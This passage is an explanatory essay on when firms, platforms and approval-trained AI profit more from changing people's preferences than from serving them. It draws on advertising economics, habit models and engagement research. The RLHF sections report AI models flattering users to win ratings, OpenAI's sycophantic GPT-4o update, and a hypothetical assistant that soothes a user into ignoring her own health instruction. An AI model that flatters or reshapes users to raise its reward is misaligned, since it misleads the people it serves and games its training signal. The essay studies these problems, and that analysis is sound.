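# When Changing Customers' Preferences Is Cheaper Than Meeting Them: Advertising, Habit, Engagement and AI Trained on Approval

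## Meeting a want and changing it

A potato chip company can sell more chips by improving the recipe, so that people who like chips get one they like better. It can also advertise, or adjust the salt, fat and texture until people who open a bag find it hard to stop and come back sooner for another. All three raise sales, and the accounts record the extra sales in the same way. Economists have debated the difference between meeting a want and changing it for about a century. The same question now comes up with online platforms that choose content to keep people watching, and with AI systems trained on human approval.

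An *optimiser* is any firm, algorithm or AI agent that adjusts what it does to raise a measured reward, such as sales, time spent or ratings. It *serves* people when it earns the reward by giving them more of what they already want, and *reshapes* them when it earns the reward by changing their tastes, beliefs or habits so that the same offer pleases them more or keeps them longer. An optimiser guided only by the reward will take whichever course raises it more for the next dollar or round of training.

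Food companies have tried both meeting wants and changing them. *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food* (Moss, 2013) draws on internal papers and interviews with more than 300 current and former industry employees. Its clearest example of meeting a want is a spaghetti sauce. In the early 1980s, the consultant Howard Moskowitz found from tasting data that about a third of Americans wanted extra-chunky sauce, which no supermarket stocked. Prego introduced one and took over the market.

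Frito-Lay, the maker of Lay's and Cheetos, had a research complex near Dallas where nearly 500 chemists, psychologists and technicians did work costing up to $30 million a year. Much of it was on the crunch, aroma and feel of a chip in the mouth. Some of this work presumably just made chips that people liked more. Some is harder to classify as meeting a want or changing it. Steven Witherly, a food scientist, told Moss that a Cheeto melts so quickly that the brain registers no calories in it, so the person keeps eating.

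### Beliefs, tastes and habits

In 1957 the psychologist Ernest Dichter wrote a report for Frito-Lay on why its chips were not selling as well as they could. He thought people liked them and felt guilty about it. He advised the company to say "toasted" instead of "fried", to pack smaller bags for customers who feared losing control, and to get restaurants to serve chips with soup, eggs and sandwiches. None of this changed the recipe. The new word was aimed at buyers' beliefs about the chips, and the restaurant plan would have made chips an ordinary part of a meal.

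Advertising can make people's beliefs more accurate or less accurate. An advertisement that tells people a product exists, or what it costs, makes it easier for them to get what they already want, but the word "toasted" gives them a wrong idea of what they are eating. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) sorts the research by how it explains why consumers respond to advertising. In the informative view, they learn something, and in the persuasive view, their tastes change. In the complementary view, tastes stay the same and the advertisement is part of what people buy. A buyer who values prestige gets more of it from a well-advertised brand, so the advertisement would itself help meet a want. Economists' conclusions about whether advertising makes people better off depend heavily on which view they hold, and Bagwell reads the evidence as showing that none of the three is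 right everywhere. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010) makes a similar distinction, in politics as well as markets, between models in which a message changes beliefs and models in which it changes preferences.

Tastes can also change without any message. In *Habitual daily intake of a sweet and fatty snack modulates reward*, Edwin Thanarajah, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2023) gave 49 people of normal weight a yoghurt twice a day for eight weeks, on top of their usual food. For 26 of them, the yoghurt was high in fat and sugar. The other 23 got one with the same calories but little fat or sugar. By the end, the first group's desire for a fat-free pudding had fallen relative to the second group's, and their brains responded more strongly to a milkshake, although the groups had not diverged in weight. So eating a product can make its alternatives less appealing. But the first group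 also wanted the fattiest pudding less, and their ratings of how much they liked the puddings, rather than wanted them, showed an effect only in a comparison the researchers had chosen in advance.

Habit formation, in which use today raises use later, requires no change of taste. Companies know the value of customers who already have the habit. Jeffrey Dunn, once Coca-Cola's president for North and South America, told Moss that if one "heavy user" quits, the company needs a great many light drinkers to make up the loss, so "it's more efficient to get my existing users to drink more." Dunn was comparing costs, though only between two groups of customers.

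The melting Cheeto fits neither definition neatly. The bag may leave the eater's tastes and beliefs unchanged, but he has still eaten more than he meant to. This is a *self-control problem*, and an optimiser can profit from it without having created it. If the first bag also makes him want the second more, it has changed his preferences too. In practice the two occur together. The psychologist Ashley Gearhardt, who wants regulators to act on how companies design food, doesn't separate them in Milbank Memorial Fund's *Ultra-Processed Food Manufacturers Are Applying Tobacco Industry Methods to Drive Overconsumption*, where she calls soda, sweets and fast food "optimized for craving, rapid intake, and repeated use".

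When the reward is a rating, a seller or an AI can also earn it by changing how a person judges one piece of work, without lastingly changing what the person wants. This is called *winning the rating*. Flattery, a confident tone and timing can all do it. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a user may think a chatbot less intelligent if it replies too fast, even though users want their answers sooner. A short pause could then raise the user's opinion of an identical answer, even though the user wants good answers no more or less than before. There is less room for this with chips, because the customer judges them by eating them, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule often cannot check the reply.

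### What sales, minutes and ratings leave out

Sales figures show that people bought more, but not why. In the 1980s Frito-Lay expected baby boomers, its largest group of customers, to eat fewer salty snacks as they reached middle age. Dwight Riskey, an expert on cravings who had joined the marketing team, followed that generation through the sales data and found that it was eating more. Better chips, advertising or stronger cravings could each explain the increase. Riskey thought people had started skipping meals and were eating snacks instead. According to Bagwell, the economist Edward Chamberlin argued in 1933 that advertising which carries price information can make buyers more sensitive to price, while advertising which creates wants can make them less so. Data on how purchases change with price can therefore narrow the explanations somewhat, but an annual sales total doesn't include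 that information.

Online, the usual measure is *engagement*, meaning recorded use of a product, such as clicks, minutes or return visits. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host. A host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. Refilling would be fine if the bowl held salad.

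Their model gives the user an impulsive side and a deliberate one. After each item, the deliberate side still wants more with probability *q*. Separately, with probability *p*, the item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding anything. If *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0, the average session lasts 1/(1 − *q*) = 10 items, all of them wanted, and a longer session means a happier user. If *p* rises to 0.9, the user goes on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) = 9 items on average after the deliberate side has had enough. The platform then sees sessions averaging 19 items, the same as if *p* had stayed at 0 and better content had raised *q* to about 0.95. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that the platform aims only to make its users happy, but it can still go wrong because it infers what they want from their behaviour.

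A profit motive makes the gap harder to close. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a music app that earns more the longer people listen. A user opens it at work to hear calm music, but other music would keep the session going longer. If the user engages with whatever the app plays, its algorithm has no incentive to choose calm tracks. To steer it toward them, the user has to engage less often, which means giving up some of the music.

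### The dependence effect

The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith gave the best-known statement of the worry about manufactured wants in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958). He argued that as a society grows richer, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies. It does so passively, when people see what their neighbours have bought and want the same, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship. Because production creates these wants, nobody can defend more production by pointing to them. Galbraith imagined a man whom demons seize each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. There would be every reason to find him the goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, he might wonder whether getting rid of some of them would be a better solution than getting more goods.

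Galbraith wrote in the chapter that spending on manufacturing a product is no more important to a modern firm's strategy than spending on manufacturing demand for it. He also thought persuasion worked only on people far removed from physical want, because a hungry man doesn't need to learn about food from an advertisement. His view implies, roughly, that changing people's preferences is cheap when their needs are met and they don't quite know what they want next.

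Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist and defender of free markets, replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He accepted the premise but denied that Galbraith's conclusions followed from it. He wrote that our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to desire the rest because we see others enjoying it. No one would feel a need for novels if no one wrote them. His own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him, but he thought it would be absurd to call it unimportant for that reason. He also denied that a producer can decide what people want. Every producer tries, but the outcome depends on what other producers do and on the example of fellow consumers. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine consumers' wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity."

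Hayek seems plainly right on the first point, that the origin of a want does not settle its worth. The second point is a factual claim about sellers in 1961, who showed one advertisement to millions of people and waited for the sales figures. A platform that picks each item for each user and sees the response within seconds is in a different position, though how different is an empirical question. "Determine" is also a very high standard. A firm can profit from shifting wants only a little, provided that this costs less than making a better product.

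### Training on approval

Chatbot developers use people's approval to make the product itself. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a model towards outputs that people rate higher. In the standard recipe, which Lambert sets out, a developer starts with a language model that has learned to continue text and trains it on sample conversations until it answers questions. The model then writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and people pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a single score for how much people would like it. Finally, the chatbot writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

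Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. If A scores one point higher, it wins about 73 per cent of the time. The formula does not include the rater's reason for preferring an answer. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an equally accurate plain one 73 per cent of the time, and a correct answer over a subtly wrong one just as often. Flattery and correctness then each add one point to the score, and training will tend to produce whichever is easier for the model to learn.

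RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and use AI models to supply many of the preference judgements. As Lambert says, the exact balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown.

Most of the human data for the leading models comes from paid professionals, who compare answers in batches under detailed written instructions. *User feedback* comes from the product's own users, who give a thumbs up or thumbs down to answers to their own questions, without instructions. Their behaviour, such as closing the tab or asking the same thing again, can also serve as an indirect rating. Users know better than any contractor what they needed, but they also get more enjoyment from being told they were right. The same concern has led Lambert and others to ask whether the person who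 writes a prompt should rate the answers. Users also come back, so a system that learns from them over time could earn better ratings later by changing the users now. This influence incentive is nearly absent with a contractor who judges one answer and moves on.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to the model GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. The model became noticeably *sycophantic*, telling people what they liked to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together caused this, including the added user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers. The small group of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

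### Who gains, and by what standard

A changed preference can be better than the old one. A teacher who gets a class to enjoy poetry is changing what the pupils like, and schools employ people to do this. Before he joined Frito-Lay, Riskey belonged to a team which found that people lose their craving for salt if they avoid salty food for long enough, and many would be glad to lose it. After leaving Coca-Cola, Dunn used methods from the soda business to sell plain baby carrots, with the slogan "Eat 'Em Like Junk Food". According to Moss, his investors were thinking only about sales. The seller hopes to gain from both carrots and chips, so the difference is whether the buyer gains too.

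That needs a standard, and the person's own wishes can provide one only while they stay the same. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than urging her to eat well. So it soothes her and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what it did, though she might have been horrified at the time she gave the instruction. For their chip-eater, Kleinberg and his co-authors favour the deliberate, long-run self over the impulsive one. That rule gives no answer for Alice, because the assistant has changed her long-run self.

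## Theory: a better product or more persuasion

A seller's profit doesn't directly depend on whether a changed preference is good for the buyer. A firm with another $10,000 to spend compares how much it would earn by improving the product with how much it would earn by advertising. Dorfman and Steiner's *Optimal Advertising and Optimal Quality* (1954) gave one of the first formal treatments of that choice, and economists still start from it.

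### The last dollar

Suppose a firm is the only seller of its product. It charges a price P, each unit costs c to make, and it spends A dollars on advertising. D is the number of units people buy, which rises with advertising and with quality. Then

profit = (P − c) × D − A.

If one more dollar of advertising sells D_A more units, the firm earns (P − c) × D_A from that dollar. It should keep spending as long as this is more than a dollar. Eventually each extra dollar sells less, because the advertising has already reached the people most likely to respond. The firm stops when (P − c) × D_A = 1.

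Better ingredients or materials add to the cost of every unit. Let k be the part of the unit cost c that the firm spends on quality. Spreading one more dollar over all D units raises k by 1/D. If demand rises by D_k units for each extra dollar of k, the firm sells D_k/D more units and earns (P − c) × D_k/D from them. It stops improving the product when this amount also equals 1. So at the best mix, the last dollar of advertising and the last dollar of quality add equal profit. Otherwise, the firm could earn more by moving a dollar from one to the other.

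Multiplying both sides of the advertising condition by A/(P × D) turns it into a rule about budgets:

A/(P × D) = [(P − c)/P] × ε, where ε = D_A × A/D.

The left side is advertising as a share of revenue. On the right, (P − c)/P is the margin rate, the share of the price left after production costs, and ε is the *advertising elasticity*, the percentage change in sales from a one per cent change in advertising. A firm with a margin rate of 40 per cent and an elasticity of 0.25 should spend 10 per cent of its revenue on advertising.

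Bagwell also lets the firm choose its price. The most profitable price makes the margin rate equal to one divided by the price elasticity, the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by one per cent. Customers who care little about price therefore give a firm both high margins and a reason to advertise heavily. So high margins on heavily advertised products do not, on their own, show that advertising caused those margins.

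The rule uses only the size of the response, so a firm can apply it without knowing whether its advertisements informed people or changed what they want.

### A worked example

Suppose the firm charges $10 for a product that costs $6 to make. It sells 100,000 units a year and spends $100,000 on advertising, which leaves a profit of $300,000. Another $10,000 of advertising pays for itself if the firm sells 2,500 more units as a result, because it makes $4 on each. That is 2.5 per cent more sales from 10 per cent more advertising, an elasticity of 0.25.

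The firm could instead spend the $10,000 on better ingredients, at 10 cents a unit. Its margin would fall to $3.90, so to earn the same $400,000 it would have to sell about 102,560 units (400,000/3.90), or 2,560 more than before. That is slightly more than the increase needed to break even on advertising, because the firm also pays the extra 10 cents on each unit sold to new customers.

Now suppose the ingredients would sell 3,000 more units, a gain of 3,000 × $3.90 − $10,000 = $1,700. If the advertising elasticity is 0.2, the extra advertising sells 2,000 units and loses $2,000, so the firm improves the product. If the elasticity is 0.4, the advertising sells 4,000 units and gains $6,000, so a firm with money for only one of the two would advertise. The choice changes at an elasticity of about 0.29, so it depends on the elasticities that real advertising achieves, which only sales data can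 show.

A high margin makes both advertising and quality worth spending on but barely favours either, and only a very thin margin makes quality noticeably less attractive than advertising. If the product costs $2 to make, advertising breaks even at 1,250 extra units and quality at about 1,270. If it costs $9, advertising breaks even at 10,000 and quality at about 11,100.

Some sellers earn the most by not persuading customers at all. Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, describes a producer who divides working time between making goods and raising the price that people will pay for them. Steedman also includes leisure, which the following example leaves out. Suppose a potter has ten hours, makes one pot an hour and can sell each for $10. If an hour spent persuading customers raises the price by 50 cents, nine pots at $10.50 bring in $94.50 instead of $100. If each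 hour raises the price by $2, the potter does best to spend two and a half hours persuading customers and the rest making seven and a half pots, which sell at $15 each and bring in $112.50. A potter who cares only about income will try to change customers' preferences only if an hour of it raises the price by more than $1.

### What tilts the choice

The firm pays for better ingredients on every unit, but it pays for an advertisement once, however many people respond. This favours advertising when sales are large. In the table, the price, unit cost and advertising budget are the same as before, and only the number of units sold changes.

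| Units sold a year | Sales increase that pays for $10,000 more advertising | Cost of 10 cents more quality on existing sales | Sales increase that pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5% (elasticity 0.5) | $5,000 | 2.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% (elasticity 0.25) | $10,000 | 2.56% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25% (elasticity 0.025) | $100,000 | 2.56% |

In practice the advantage of size is smaller than this. A firm with a million customers probably has to reach more people to move its sales by the same percentage. It would also spend more than $100,000, adding to the budget until the last dollar again earned only a dollar. Bagwell cites one reason returns fall, which the economist S. A. Ozga gave in 1960. As more people learn about a product, more of its advertising reaches people who already know about it.

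Software removes much of the difference. A developer who spends $10,000 on fixing a slow feature pays once for every copy. If each sale brings in $4, the fix breaks even at 2,500 extra sales, as $10,000 of advertising would, whether the developer has 50,000 customers or a million. A chatbot is somewhere in between, because its developer pays for training once but for computing every time the model answers. A learned habit of flattering people adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer, while having the model check its work at length makes every answer more expensive.

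The calculation so far counts only what advertising earns in its first year. Levy and Simon (1989), in *A generalization that makes useful the Dorfman–Steiner theorem with respect to advertising*, include later years. Let b be the share of the business won by advertising that stays for another year, and d the value today of a dollar received next year. If one more dollar of advertising earns f′ this year, it earns bd × f′ next year in today's money, (bd)² × f′ the year after, and so on, for a total of f′/(1 − bd). The firm should advertise until this total is one dollar, so that f′ = 1 − bd. With b = 0.5 and d = 0.9, the last dollar has to earn only 55 cents in the first year. In the worked example, the break-even elasticity drops from 0.25 to about 0.14, or to 0.07 if b is 0.8.

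So a message that gives people a lasting taste for the product can be worth several times as much as one that wins a single sale. Better quality also wins customers who stay, but the firm must keep paying for better ingredients to keep them, while it may need to spend less to maintain a changed taste.

Repeat purchases can also give sellers of better products more reason to advertise. Phillip Nelson, one of the main contributors to the informative view, gave three reasons in the 1970s why buyers can learn something about quality even from an advertisement without facts in it. One is that advertising reminds people of a brand they have tried, and this is worth most to a seller whose customers were satisfied the last time. Good products would then advertise more, and buyers who simply followed the advertising would do fairly well. Bagwell cites Richard Schmalensee's objection that a worse product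 is often cheaper to make, so each extra sale earns more. Advertising would become more profitable for the firm in the example if it made its product worse by switching to ingredients that cost 50 cents less and nobody noticed. Its margin would rise to $4.50, and another $10,000 of advertising would break even at about 2,220 units instead of 2,500.

Much therefore depends on whether buyers notice better quality. Nelson distinguished *search goods*, whose quality people can judge before they pay, from *experience goods*, whose quality they can judge only after use. If buyers cannot detect an improvement even after using the product, D_k is zero and even a cheap improvement does not pay. Braithwaite, writing on advertising in 1928, doubted that a brand's reputation protects buyers much, partly because people who judge quality poorly may keep buying an inferior product for a long time.

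The evidence in Bagwell's survey does not support a general link between advertising and quality in either direction. In a 1984 study of American optometrists, John Kwoka measured quality by the length of an eye examination. In states that allowed advertising, optometrists who advertised gave shorter examinations than those in states that restricted it, while those who did not advertise gave longer ones. Both groups charged less than optometrists in the restrictive states. Kwoka thought average quality was higher where optometrists could advertise, though a later study using other measures of quality disputed this. Bagwell concludes that heavily advertised products are more likely to be good when the advertisements contain direct information about them.

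### Three views of why advertising works

Bagwell's persuasive, informative and complementary views are three explanations of why advertising raises demand. Which one applies determines whether the firm is serving its customers or changing their preferences.

Until about 1950, economists usually took the persuasive view. Braithwaite described advertising as a cost that firms incur to change how much people value goods, so that people buy the wrong amounts by the standard of their earlier preferences. Joan Robinson wrote in 1933 that a firm that finds its market "becoming uncomfortably perfect" can use advertising to attach customers to itself. Attached customers are less sensitive to price, so prices rise, and a new firm has to spend heavily to win them away. In support of this, William Comanor and Thomas Wilson found that, among 41 consumer-goods industries, those that advertised more relative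 to sales were more profitable. But the Dorfman–Steiner rule predicts the same pattern if high margins came first and made advertising worthwhile.

Supporters of the informative view, many of them at the University of Chicago in the 1960s, assumed that tastes stay fixed and that people don't know what is for sale. George Stigler argued that prices for the same good differ because finding the cheapest seller takes effort, which advertising reduces. Lester Telser found that in food, soap and cosmetics, market shares were less stable where firms advertised more, which is hard to explain if advertising mainly keeps customers from switching.

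A simple model of the informative view assumes that each advertisement reaches one consumer at random and that people buy only products they have heard of. If there are as many advertisements as consumers, about 63 per cent of consumers see at least one. With twice as many advertisements, about 86 per cent do. Each new customer already had a use for the product. *A Theory of Dynamic Product Awareness and Targeted Advertising* (Cavenaile, Celik and colleagues, 2026) updates this view by modelling firms that spread awareness and aim their advertising at the people who value the product most. On these assumptions, better targeting helps a firm to serve people.

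The complementary view also keeps tastes fixed, but it does not require advertising to contain information. Stigler and Gary Becker proposed in 1977 that people ultimately want something like prestige, which they produce from a product and its advertising together. A household that uses X units of the product gets g(A) × X of what it wants, where A is the amount of advertising and g rises with A, so more advertising makes each unit yield more. Stigler and Becker added that the household may believe this "correctly or incorrectly". That is a large concession, because a false belief about the product then raises demand in the same way as a real gain in prestige.

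Buyers' sensitivity to price can help separate informative from persuasive advertising, but it is much harder to tell persuasive from complementary advertising by what people buy. Bagwell gives a model in which advertising multiplies every consumer's valuation of the product by the same factor. Consumers make the same purchases at the same prices whether their tastes changed or the advertising gave them something extra to enjoy, but it is still disputed whether they are better off.

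### Which tastes to judge by

A simple numerical version of that model shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose an app costs nothing to copy and has a hundred possible buyers, whose valuations are spread evenly from $0 to $10. The developer earns the most by charging $5, which brings in $250 from 50 buyers. The developer then spends $30 on a campaign that raises everyone's valuation by a fifth, so the range becomes $0 to $12. The best price is now $6, the same 50 people buy the app, and revenue is $300. After paying for the campaign, the developer is $20 better off.

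| Standard | Buyers | Developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes before the campaign | −$50 | +$20 | −$30 |
| Tastes after the campaign | −$50 | +$20 | −$30 |
| Fixed tastes for the app and its advertising together | +$25 | +$20 | +$45 |

The two negative totals follow the method of Dixit and Norman's *Advertising and Welfare*, a 1976 working paper published as a journal article in 1978. The method requires using the same tastes to judge the outcomes with and without advertising. By the old tastes, 50 people paid a dollar more for an app they would have bought anyway. By the new tastes, they value the app more, but with those tastes they would have valued it just as much at $5. Either way, the buyers lose $50 to the developer, and the $30 spent on the campaign produces no benefit.

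Dixit and Norman found that a small increase in advertising changes total welfare by the change in profit minus the price rise times the number of units people were already buying. In the example, that is $20 − 50 × $1 = −$30. A monopolist advertises until a little more would add nothing to profit. If that last bit of advertising raises the price, total welfare falls, so the firm has advertised too much. Dixit and Norman found the case for excess even stronger when several firms compete, because each spends partly to take customers from the others.

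The argument holds only if advertising raises the price and gives buyers nothing of value in itself. Bagwell finds the evidence on price mixed, and in the informative model with constant production costs, advertising does not change the price. Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, found another gap in the argument when there is more than one consumer. Dixit and Norman assume that the people who would want the product most after the advertising were already getting it before. If a campaign leads different people to buy the product, and they value it more, Dixit and Norman's calculation leaves out that gain. The app's campaign does not change who buys it, so there is no such gain in this case.

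Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, keep preferences fixed and add advertising to the list of things people have preferences about. They therefore reject the idea that there are two sets of tastes to choose between. Their theory of rational addiction, in which people take up a habit knowing what it will do to them, takes the same approach. On this view, an app with a campaign is a different product from the app alone. The 50 buyers value the app with its campaign at $9 on average, compared with $7.50 for the app alone. That is a gain of $75, of which the developer takes $50 through the higher price. If the campaign cost $60, the developer would refuse to pay for it, even though the developer and buyers together would gain from it, so a monopolist may advertise too little.

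In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker and Murphy call something a good if people would pay for it and a bad if they would have to be paid to accept it. They think much television advertising is a bad, since it makes viewers anxious, envious or guilty and still raises demand for the product. The programmes compensate people for watching it. They compare advertising with horror films, which frighten people who have paid to be frightened, and which nobody accuses of changing tastes. Becker even thought consumers' behaviour was easier to explain if many advertisements lower their wellbeing than if they raise it.

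The economist John Quiggin takes this as support for Galbraith. His *Becker and Murphy on advertising* (2006) compares advertisements to the salted nuts that a bar puts out to sell beer. An advertisement can raise demand by making a pair of shoes more exciting to wear, or by making people unhappy with the shoes they have. Viewers demand programmes in return for watching advertisements, so most advertising is a bad rather than a good by Becker and Murphy's own test. Quiggin would tax billboards, which give passers-by nothing in return.

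The welfare gain in the app example is real only if people know roughly what the advertising does to them and can avoid it. Those conditions seem reasonable for someone who buys basketball shoes for the image, but much less so for someone who buys fried chips because the bag says "toasted". A customer who eats more of the chips because he thinks they are lighter would probably not call that a benefit if he learned the truth. Bagwell also points out that people can hardly avoid an advertisement on a passing bus.

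The theory makes a testable prediction that if advertising makes a product more enjoyable, using the product should make its advertising more enjoyable. Tuchman, Nair and Gardete (2015) tested this in *Complementarities in Consumption and the Consumer Demand for Advertising*, using Nielsen data on more than 100,000 purchases of one kind of packaged good and about 1.5 million television advertisements, including how much of each advertisement stayed on the screen. Households that had bought more of a brand because it was cheap later skipped fewer of its advertisements. This is good evidence that products and advertisements can be complements, if past prices affect skipping only through purchases. It cannot settle which tastes to judge by, since a person may enjoy advertisements for a brand he came to want because of earlier advertising.

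In a special case, persuasion leaves buyers worse off whether they are judged by their old tastes or their new ones. Steedman describes two groups who trade two goods in fixed supply. The sellers use up some of their goods on changing the buyers' preferences, which gets them a better rate of exchange, and they end up consuming more of both goods. The buyers must then have less of both, so they are worse off by any tastes that favour having more. They could have gained only if the persuasion itself counts as a third good, as Becker and Murphy would allow.

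The dispute also affects estimates for whole economies. In *Style over substance*, Cavenaile, Celik and colleagues (2024) fitted a model to data on American listed companies. Firms in the model can spend on research to become more productive or on advertising to make their products seem better than their rivals'. Since 1980 research and development has averaged 2.44 per cent of American GDP and advertising 2.20 per cent. Without advertising, firms in the model do more research and the economy grows faster, which suggests that persuasion crowds out some improvement. Cavenaile and colleagues note that other parameter values could reverse this result. Pau Roldan-Blanco, a co-author, argues in Divulga UAB's *Style over Substance* (2025) that firms shift further from innovation to advertising as digital technology makes advertising cheaper.

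Even so, removing advertising lowers welfare by 0.86 per cent in the main version of the model, because advertising moves sales towards the most efficient firms. In that version, any value that advertising adds in buyers' eyes counts as real. When the researchers treat more of the advertising as pure manipulation and judge purchases by the tastes people would have had without it, the loss shrinks and can become a gain. They would still tax advertising rather than abolish it, at 62.9 per cent in the main version, because a tax reduces what large firms spend merely to cancel out each other's campaigns.

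## Theory: habit and competition for attention

Firms can also raise later demand without advertising, because using some products makes people want them more. Economists modelled such habits long before social media, and they now apply the same ideas to online platforms that earn money from people's time.

### Rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) assume that how much a person enjoys a product depends on how much of it he has used before. Each use adds to a stock S, and a fraction δ of the stock fades each year, so if he uses c units a year, the stock changes by c − δS. For a harmful product, a larger stock leaves him worse off at any given level of use (tolerance). It can also make another unit worth more to him, so using the product today leads him to use more later (reinforcement).

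The person in the model foresees all this. He compares the pleasure of another unit with its full price, which is the shop price plus the money value of the harm it will do him later. A larger stock can raise both, and the product is addictive for him only if the pleasure rises more than the full price. This condition is (σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS, where α_cS measures how much a larger stock adds to the value of another unit, −α_SS measures how fast the harm from extra stock grows, and σ is the rate at which he discounts the future. Impatient people have a high σ, so they form harmful habits more easily.

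For example, a chip-eater might eat 0.3S − 10 bags a year, where S is his stock of past consumption, a fifth of which fades each year. At a stock of 100, he eats 20 bags, which replace the 20 that fade. At 110, he eats 23 while 22 fade, so his stock grows and he eats more each year. At 90, he eats 17 while 18 fade, so his stock shrinks and he gradually gives up chips. A promotion that moved him from 90 to 110 would turn a customer the firm was losing into one who buys more each year. In a more realistic version, his eating would level off at some high amount. Becker and Murphy use such tipping points to explain why few people smoke just a little.

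On this theory, the chip-eater doesn't need protecting from himself, because he knew what each bag would do to him and thought it worth it. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), keep the stock of past consumption but give the person a self-control problem. Suppose a cigarette brings pleasure worth 6 immediately and harm worth 10 later, and a smoker gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. When he decides today whether to smoke tomorrow, he halves both numbers, to 3 and 5, and decides against it. When tomorrow comes, he halves only the harm, so he compares 6 with 5 and smokes.

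Gruber and Köszegi tested whether smokers look ahead, using tax increases that American states had passed but not yet put into effect. Smoking fell before the price rose, as expected both if smokers' preferences are consistent over time and if they have self-control problems. Gruber and Köszegi could not distinguish the two theories with their data, but the theories lead to very different policies. If smokers are consistent, a tax should cover only the harm they do to others. If they have self-control problems, it should also cover some of the harm they do to themselves, which Gruber and Köszegi put at about $30 a pack, a hundred times the harm to others. Even a modest self-control problem could raise the best tax by at least a dollar a pack. So people's purchases can show that a product is habit-forming and that its buyers think ahead, without showing whether the habit is good for them.

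### Losing money to build a habit

Sellers of habit-forming goods have a reason to lose money on early sales. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, estimated from American state data for 1955 to 1985 that a 10 per cent price rise lasting one year cuts cigarette sales by about 3 per cent that year and 1.5 per cent the next, when the price is back to normal. A temporary price cut should likewise raise sales in both years.

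The firm in the earlier example makes a product for $6 and sells it for $10. Suppose it offers new customers their first unit for $4 and loses $2 on each. If that purchase leads to half a purchase a year later, a quarter the year after and so on, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the profit from later sales is worth 4 × 0.45/(1 − 0.45) = $3.27 today. The firm gains $1.27 per customer without improving the product or advertising it.

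Selling cheaply to beginners pays only if the firm expects to keep them as customers. When smokers can easily switch brands, a company that sells beginners cheap cigarettes is partly creating customers for its rivals. A new habit is also worth less when the market is expected to shrink, because it will lead to fewer sales. A company with market power then does better by charging its existing smokers more. Becker and colleagues note that American cigarette companies raised prices in the 1980s, apparently because they expected smoking to keep falling.

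The seller's most profitable prices also depend on whether customers foresee the habit. *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* (Triviza, 2024) models a monopolist that, when customers understand the product, sells every unit at cost and takes its profit through a fixed fee. If customers don't foresee the habit, the monopolist earns more from a "bargain then rip-off" contract, which combines a fee with a first unit priced below cost and a second priced above it. The cheap first unit makes customers more likely to want the second. They underestimate how likely they are to want it, so its high price does little to deter them from signing. Mobile phone contracts often have this shape, with a monthly fee, an allowance and high charges beyond it.

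If the habit mostly adds enjoyment, customers undervalue such a contract when they sign it and get more than they paid for. If the habit mostly does harm, they overvalue the contract, and the seller can charge more than it is worth to them. In Triviza's model, competition between sellers lowers the fixed fee but doesn't change which units are cheap and which are expensive.

### Two platforms and four hours

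Most online platforms are free, so they compete through the design of their service instead of price. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models a platform that can make its service worse and still get more of people's time. The paper's examples include endless scrolling, intrusive notifications and loot boxes, which are random prizes in video games.

Each platform chooses a level of addictiveness, d. The user sees these levels, decides which platforms to join, and then divides her time among them. Spending time a on a platform gives her satisfaction u(a, d), which rises with a, but each extra hour adds less than the one before. A higher d lowers her satisfaction at every a but increases the satisfaction each extra hour adds. She would therefore rather join a less addictive platform, but once she has joined several, she spends more time on the more addictive ones. The platform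 earns money in proportion to her time. In the basic model, raising d costs the platform nothing, so its only risk is that she won't join.

One of the paper's formulas for a user's satisfaction is u = 1 − e^(−ρ(a − d)), where a is the hours she spends on the platform, d is the hours she needs to reach zero, and ρ can be set to 1. Zero is the satisfaction she would have had if she had never joined, so with d = 1 she needs an hour on the platform to get back to it. Suppose she has four hours to divide between two platforms, A and B, and no other use for the time. She moves minutes from one to the other until the last minute adds the same satisfaction on both, which happens when a − d is equal on the two platforms.

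| Addictiveness of A and B | Hours on A and B | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 1.73 |
| 1 and 0 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 1.55 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1.26 |
| 1.38 and 1.38 | 2 and 2 | 0.93 |

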